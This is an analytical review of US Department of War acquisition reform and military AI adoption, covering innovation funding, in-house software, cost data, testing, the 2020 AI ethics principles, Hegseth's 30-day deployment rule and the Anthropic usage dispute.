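Porteous's April 2026 article is about a fund that portfolio executives could spend without taking money from a named program. Hegseth ordered it in January in the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). Starting with the fiscal year 2028 budget, each portfolio executive must include an "innovation insertion increment", a sum for adding new capabilities quickly. If Congress agrees, the money will be available before anyone knows which prototype will need it, so a trial that succeeded in December 2027 could lead to an order within months.

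Porteous wanted strict rules on who gets the funding. The technology should be new to the portfolio and come from a company without an existing contract there. An investor or another agency should already have paid to turn it into a prototype that works in realistic conditions. She proposed publishing the share of each fund that went to such companies, and suggested that Congress make this reporting a condition of the money.

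Porteous argues that program offices tend to spend flexible money on what they already own. She says money from the Rapid Innovation Fund and other accounts disappeared into existing programs while officials kept poor records of what reached the field. The memo gives her grounds for concern because it sets no minimum size for the fund and permits "spiral upgrades" and the replacement of components, both of which can mean improving an old system. Some upgrades are worth having, though, and a new AI model inside an old radar may be more useful than a new radar. Porteous heads business development at a company, EarthTraq, and newcomers would gain from her rules. Her reporting proposal would be useful even to someone who rejected her other proposals.

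Her historical examples are less helpful. Admiral Hyman Rickover's submarine reactor and SpaceX's reusable rocket both succeeded despite official doubt, but Rickover had funding from the Atomic Energy Commission and SpaceX had Elon Musk's fortune and commercial customers. These cases show that a determined sponsor can get a prototype across the gap, but not that a modest fund in each portfolio would do the same.

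### Build the applications in-house

Green (2026) argues in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* that the department should buy computing infrastructure, access to AI models and tools for AI agents, then let its own developers build nearly all of its applications instead of buying them. These developers would work in environments that already had security approval, which would remove most of the wait for an authority to operate. Program offices would post their needs, and software teams from different services would bid for the work.

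His evidence is a project from an Army pilot. In less than 20 hours of focused work over two weekends, he used AI agents to build a searchable collection of acquisition laws and regulations equivalent to about 60,000 pages. The AI usage cost roughly $1,700. A standard government model estimated that the same 9,500 lines of code would take a four-person team 12 to 13 months and cost $840,000 to $1.2 million.

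The comparison makes the project look somewhat better than it was. The $1,700 excludes Green's time and the approved environment the Army provided, and the estimating model relies on the amount of code, which is a doubtful guide to cost when an AI agent writes it. Green also gives no figure for how reliably the collection returns the right regulation. Even if a contractor had charged a tenth of the lower estimate, though, Green's version would still have been far cheaper. Upkeep is the harder question. Green handed the project, with plain-English documentation, to a colleague who had not worked on it, but one handover does not show whether a payroll system could be maintained this way for ten years.

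*Every Soldier a Software Builder* (Joyce 2026) offers some support, noting that Air Force, Army and Marine Corps software units have shown over the past decade that military personnel can build useful programs when they have the right tools. Industry executives writing in War on the Rocks disagree. In their experience, government teams that build their own platforms to avoid depending on a vendor spend their time on infrastructure and end up depending on the homemade platform. The executives acknowledge that they may have a commercial stake. Their objection applies less to Green's plan than it first seems to, because he would buy the infrastructure and build only what runs on it.

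Green would go further than Plumb in breaking up the bundles. He wants the services to eventually leave large commercial data platforms and let AI agents retrieve data from its original source through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The 2027 budget request includes about $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. Green fears that each new connection to one of these platforms makes it harder to leave. He accepts that the protocol has security problems and suggests a pilot first.

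### Train people to buy

McNally and Gansberger (2026), in *To Implement Acquisition Transformation, Empower Military Mavericks*, blame a shortage of skill. They argue that the Pentagon has for a decade had the legal power to buy commercial technology quickly, but too few people know how to use that power. They want the Defense Innovation Unit to become a "weapons school" for commercial buying, like the schools to which the Navy and Air Force send promising aviators before returning them to their units as instructors. It would select, train and certify service members, then send them back to teach others.

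McNally and Gansberger base their case on the unit's own history. It has run hundreds of commercial solutions openings since 2016, through small groups whose knowledge never spread far. Many of the service members who took part damaged their careers because the services did not reward the work. The two therefore consider promotion as important as training. This is the most convincing part of their case, since an ambitious officer will avoid a posting that damages careers, however good the training is. The hundreds of competitions gave the unit experience to teach, but that record doesn't show how many of its prototypes the services went on to buy in quantity.

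Hegseth's January Department of War memo would make the school easier to set up. In it, he already names the unit as the center of expertise for adopting commercial technology and asks it to use short-term appointments where possible. But a well-trained officer with no money to spend would still have to wait for the next budget.

### Should every prototype survive?

Melissa Flagg, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for research, argues in The National Interest's *No Time to Waste* that most new ideas fail and that the department should use the valley of death, the gap between prototype and purchase, to get rid of mediocre ones. A prototype may be easy to hack, impossible to make in quantity or not useful enough. But good ideas also fail there because leaders have not decided which problems they will pay to solve, and more bridge funding would not change that.

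In Brookings' *Why can't the Pentagon buy the cutting-edge technology it needs?*, Melanie Sisson similarly argues that the department's main problem is that it doesn't know what to buy. Her counterexample is the Marine Corps, which worked out what small, dispersed units would have to do in a war with China. It then stopped waiting for a more advanced drone and bought a proven one, the MQ-9 Reaper. She writes that the acquisition process is a hurdle, but not a barrier, for a buyer with a clear purpose.

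Under Hegseth's reforms, the department is to give companies a ranked list of operational problems instead of detailed specifications, and to end projects that do not justify their cost. This would meet Flagg's objection if officials ranked the problems honestly and kept to the ranking. It would not help a company that solved the top problem in December but could not be paid until the October after next, so the budget calendar still causes even good products to fail.

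Nobody in this debate offers a good measure of the problem's size, and neither Porteous nor Plumb says what share of prototypes reaches production. The poor records on earlier funds that Porteous complains about may be part of the reason. Even a reliable percentage would be hard to interpret, because a low one could mean either that the department was wasting good technology or that it was testing bold ideas and rejecting the bad ones.

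### A second gap after the first order

Some companies now run into difficulty later. *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), by Brian Katz for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a "second valley of death" between production and a lasting place in the budget. A company may sell tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each year and still depend on someone choosing to renew the order. To build factories, it needs a program of record worth $100 million or more over several years.

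Katz gives three reasons why few companies get one. The commands that use a product seldom control long-term budgets. New programs usually need money from old ones, which contractors and members of Congress defend. And as the decision moves up through a service's headquarters to Congress, more people can block it and fewer are responsible for the result.

Defense start-ups received 1.3 percent of Pentagon contract obligations in 2025, up from 0.6 percent in 2024. The share more than doubled from a small base, but a few large contracts could account for most of the growth, so it does not show how many prototypes succeeded. Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defense company that would benefit from longer commitments, but investors' mood gives his warning some support. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) found "growing unease" in the sector in October 2026 despite record capital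 and defense budgets.

The new innovation fund would help with a first order but do little about Katz's gap. He suggests funding the later stage too, on condition that officials decide by a deadline whether to expand, postpone or end each purchase. He also wants them to reward program managers for cutting weaker old systems. Without such cuts, a larger number of successful first orders would only increase competition for the same permanent funding.

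### Cost data and testing

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice and Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington, think the reformers have misread the cause of the delays. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, written a month before Hegseth's announcement, Toh and Gledhill (2025) worried that bills then in Congress would remove the pricing information and product tests the department needs to judge what it buys.

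The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors on some large deals to certify that their cost data is accurate, complete and current. The bills would have raised the threshold from $2 million to $10 million. Contractors already keep many deals below the current threshold. The parts supplier TransDigm did so with 95 percent of its military contracts from January 2017 to June 2019, and the department's inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits. Commercial products are exempt at any price, on the theory that the market keeps their prices fair. But the exemption also covers products that are only similar to commercial ones, including the Army's licenses for Maven. Few companies sell anything comparable, so the buyer has little to check the price against.

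On testing, Toh and Gledhill point to the Army's augmented-reality headset. They value the Army's 2018 agreement with Microsoft at $22 billion. In 2022, auditors found that officials had not defined how satisfied soldiers would need to be with the headset. By October 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without settling on an effective prototype. The project, a good example of a prototype that lasted too long, used the flexible type of agreement that reformers favor. One failure cannot show that such agreements usually go wrong, but their use has grown from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, so a bad one can now be very expensive.

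The November overhaul went in the direction they feared. The Department of War's strategy called for less test oversight and fewer contract rules, especially those under the 1962 law. The department argued that the services could oversee most tests themselves and that more competitors would bring prices down. It also said it would hire more people to run tests and fewer to manage them. McCusker and Ferrari would judge officials more on cost, speed and performance in the field, and less on whether they followed each procedure.

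Competition is a reasonable way to control prices where several companies can do the job, but a weak one for a system like Maven, which the department would find hard to replace. For such a system, Plumb's plan may protect the department better than cost data would, because a vendor has less room to overcharge a customer who can leave. Toh and Gledhill also cite evidence against the idea that cost rules cause most delays. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data.

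Reports on results can't replace early tests because they arrive after the department has bought the product. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a former Army aviation officer's study for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends that the department modernize testing and oversight rather than abandon them. Steckler expects troops to use AI only as widely as they trust it, so a prototype that skips its tests may get a production order and then go unused.

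## Have ethics and testing kept up with the push for speed?

Ethics and testing have mostly not kept up. The ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020 are still in force, but the office that helps project teams apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that troops get new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry argued in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in War on the Rocks, that the department's ability to test AI had not grown to match that pace. They overstate parts of their case, but federal auditors have since found some of the same weaknesses.

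### From Project Maven to five principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video and other imagery with AI. Google worked on the project, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested against helping the government with surveillance that could lead to killing, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Google decided not to renew its contract.

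The Defense Innovation Board began its study of AI ethics at about the same time. It held public listening sessions at two universities, and in a classified session it checked its ideas against intelligence about how AI might be used in war. Michael McQuade, a board member, said the board had heard from people who believed there was no ethical use of AI. The board wanted the discussion to happen "long before there has been an incident". It presented its draft on October 31, 2019, and the defense secretary adopted an edited version the following February.

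The Defense Department's five AI ethics principles cover office software as well as weapons. They would apply, for example, to a program that picks out missile launchers in drone video. The table compares the Defense Innovation Board's draft with the final text, as given in Lopez (2020), *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*.

| Principle | What it asks for in this case | What changed from the draft |
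|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The commander uses judgment and care, and remains responsible for how the unit uses the program | "Care" is new, but responsibility for "outcomes" has gone |
| Equitable | Developers look for unintended bias, such as a habit of mistaking one region's farm trucks for launchers | The department promises to "minimize" bias, not "avoid" it, and no longer mentions harm to people |
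| Traceable | Staff understand how the program works and can inspect its data sources and design records | This now applies to "relevant personnel", not just technical experts |
| Reliable | Developers define what the program is for, and testers check it for that use throughout its life | Testers check "effectiveness" in place of "robustness", which is how well a system copes with varied conditions |
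| Governable | The unit can shut the program down if it behaves in unintended ways | The text no longer specifies human or automatic shutdown, or mentions escalation |

Some of the edits made the principles firmer. The board's "should" became "will", and the expectation of understanding a system now covers operators as well as engineers. Dropping "outcomes" was a step back, because the principles no longer expressly hold a commander responsible for the result if they used a tool carefully but still hit the wrong building, although the law of war still applies.

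The board had argued in public over whether a person must always be able to stop an AI weapon. A weapon slow enough for someone to intervene might be too slow to be useful, so the board settled for an off switch that could work automatically, according to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*. The final wording also allows an automatic off switch.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in war, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". In Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), she pointed out that "appropriate" levels of judgment could mean many things. The phrase came from the department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and Brookings explains that the board kept it because conditions in the field differ too much for a more precise general rule. That is a fair reason not to write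 one rule for every system, but the department could have defined the word for particular kinds of system, such as software that recommends targets. Suchman's objection has less force against the reliability principle, since an auditor can check whether a team has defined a use and tested for it.

The department argued that AI principles would help it compete. Jack Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, told reporters that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years. The department explained why in a 2022 plan, saying that people hesitate less to use a system they trust.

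### Are the principles still in force?

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI are still in force, but they have little backing. The deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a May 2021 Department of Defense memo, which added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and testing. In January 2026 Hegseth instead used "Responsible AI", the department's name for this effort, to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. He neither named the 2020 principles nor withdrew them. Defense One (2026) noted that his strategy omitted the ethical use of AI. In a speech that month he said the days of "equitable AI" were gone, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, although "equitable" is one of the five principles. He also told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his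 strategy, so the principles could still change.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the principles as part of the department's current approach. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most had taken at least first steps toward following the principles. But four respondents said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the department had 378 reported uses of AI in all, so ten answers cannot show how common these gaps are.

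The auditors' findings about staff and meetings cover the whole department. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit, reports that the department's main council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities. In April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The CDAO was unlikely to fill its seven vacant posts while it reorganized after its move to research and engineering. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by October 22.

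Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. Project teams understood that the tenets mattered, but ignoring them broke no rule.

### Thirty days from release to use

The Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's AI strategy as a six-page memo on January 9. He wrote that military AI would be a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of "imperfect alignment". His main orders were:

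- The CDAO must arrange with vendors to put their latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board under Emil Michael may waive the department's own rules, though not laws. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting, hiring and authorities to operate.
- Seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and a set of AI agents for managing battles, must have a first demonstration by their intended users within six months.
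- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

Hegseth also wanted figures on how fast projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. His nearest equivalent to a measure of accuracy was a benchmark for "objectivity", which he introduced as a remedy for political bias. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the military needs factually accurate AI. But he asked in the institute's *Tech leader* what objectivity would mean for a model that assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets.

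### Anthropic and the Iran campaign

The demand for "any lawful use" bore directly on a dispute with Anthropic, which tried to enforce limits on how the department used its Claude model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of mass surveillance at home and of weapons that would choose on their own whom to kill. Hegseth's worry was also reasonable, because a commander can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might restrict partway through. But a contract that allows any lawful use doesn't make the model good at every lawful use.

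The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On October 13, 2026, the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, Bot Mutiny reports. The department had already raised the number of leading AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight on May 1. This made it less dependent on any single vendor but multiplied the testing required, because a good result for one company's model is weak evidence about another's. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department did not add testing facilities, staff or lawyers to match.

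US forces used Claude in combat during the dispute. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, report that Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. They put the pace at more than double that of the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon figures they cite from Breaking Defense.

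A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Whether that left time to check each one properly depends on how many people were checking and how many of the targets were already on a list before the war. Kane and Chaudhry give neither number, nor any rate of mistaken targets. The figures are good evidence that AI had become central to the department's operations, but not of how well it worked.

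### Where testing fell behind

Kane and Chaudhry think the January strategy was right to remove barriers that should have gone long ago, and that the department now has to build up the policies, staff and facilities that would let AI spread beyond a few keen offices. Older military AI did one task and stayed the same, so the department could test it once and then use it for years. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so the department has to keep testing them.

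They expect some operators to put too much trust in an untested model's fluent answers and exact coordinates, and others to stop using the model after it goes wrong in ways nobody warned them about. The second problem has happened with a much simpler system, the Army's Patriot air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its operators did not understand how its automation worked. After the second incident, the military effectively took it out of service for the rest of the invasion, Paul Scharre writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026).

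Their figures on how often models invent facts are weaker evidence. They cite HalluLens, a public test from April 2025, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions and described things that do not exist up to 94 percent of the time. A department that kept to the 30-day rule would have replaced all of those models by August 2026. The questions also differ from the work of a targeting system, which draws on intelligence reports and imagery. Still, the test's age somewhat helps their main argument, because a commander cannot learn much about a model released last month from a public benchmark that is 16 months old, and somebody would have to test the new model quickly on military tasks.

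Kane and Chaudhry also write that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and made no statement about the projects' progress. The second claim is overstated, because the department announced the launch of its battle-management project, Agent Network, in June, and officials released user numbers for GenAI.mil in July. But neither announcement showed that a system improves the work, which was the purpose of the demonstrations due in July.

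They are also too hard on the memorandum on AI and national security that President Trump signed on June 5. They write that it required new models to be in use within a month and made no office responsible for assurance. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which lists assurance as one of its four "pillars", along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also called for plans for an AI test range and ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

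Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum came with no money for assurance. The test range, for example, depends on Congress funding it. EPIC, a privacy group, instead complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

Congress has given testing some protection. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because it is law. The department will still need people to carry out the assessments, and it has been slow to determine how many such people it has. As of September 2025, a GAO recommendation that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce was still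 open.

### A planning test at Nellis

A 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada suggests what faster adoption could offer. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), published in Cogs of War, describes how an AI system and human planners each drew up courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander. Evaluators then rated whether each plan could work, given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces available.

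| | AI system | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Less than a minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans rated viable | 97 percent | 48 percent |

Richards and Arrington caution that the exercise was a two-week sprint and that the 97 percent comes from a single vendor's tool. The vendor had first cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format and translated the written material for the software. If that preparation took hours, the AI saved much less time than the table suggests, at least for the first plan. A viable plan is also only one that could be carried out. It isn't necessarily the best plan, and its viability doesn't show how it would fare against an enemy who adapts. One operator called the results an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

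Even so, this is the kind of test the Defense Innovation Board had in mind in 2019, when it recommended benchmarks that compare AI with human performance. The human score puts an AI system's errors in context, since about half of the human plans in this test failed. Richards and Arrington want the next trial to use a real headquarters, with fewer people producing information but about as many as now coordinating it and taking responsibility for it. They warn that a headquarters with too few staff might not survive a broken network link or the loss of a section chief in a crisis.

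### Is slowness the greater danger?

If a tool like the one at Nellis works, every month without it does harm. Plumb made this point about officials who count only the risks of adopting software. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, goes further. The Brennan Center, a critic of the rush to adopt AI, quotes him as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System and would gain from faster buying. It is also very hard to establish whether deterrence has failed, let alone whether rules on buying software are to blame.

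Scharre wants the department to move faster too, but he calls it a fallacy that ethics policy holds it back. He blames bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change, and thinks assurance now has to catch up. He offers no figures, but others support him. The budget calendar and security approvals can each delay a project by more than a year. The responsible AI office had three staff and its council did not meet for most of a year, so they are very unlikely to have delayed hundreds of projects.

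Testing is a harder case because it does take time, and Hegseth named it among the blockers. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Those recommendations are compatible with Toh and Gledhill's warning about skipped tests.

How much testing is worth waiting for depends on what the AI is for. Letting people use a memo-drafting model may be the quickest way to find its faults, and a bad draft wastes only an afternoon, but a model that ranks targets badly can kill the wrong people before anyone notices a pattern. The Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 that the JAIC sort the department's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could go into service quickly and the others would get more scrutiny, but Hegseth's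 30-day rule sets the same deadline for both groups.
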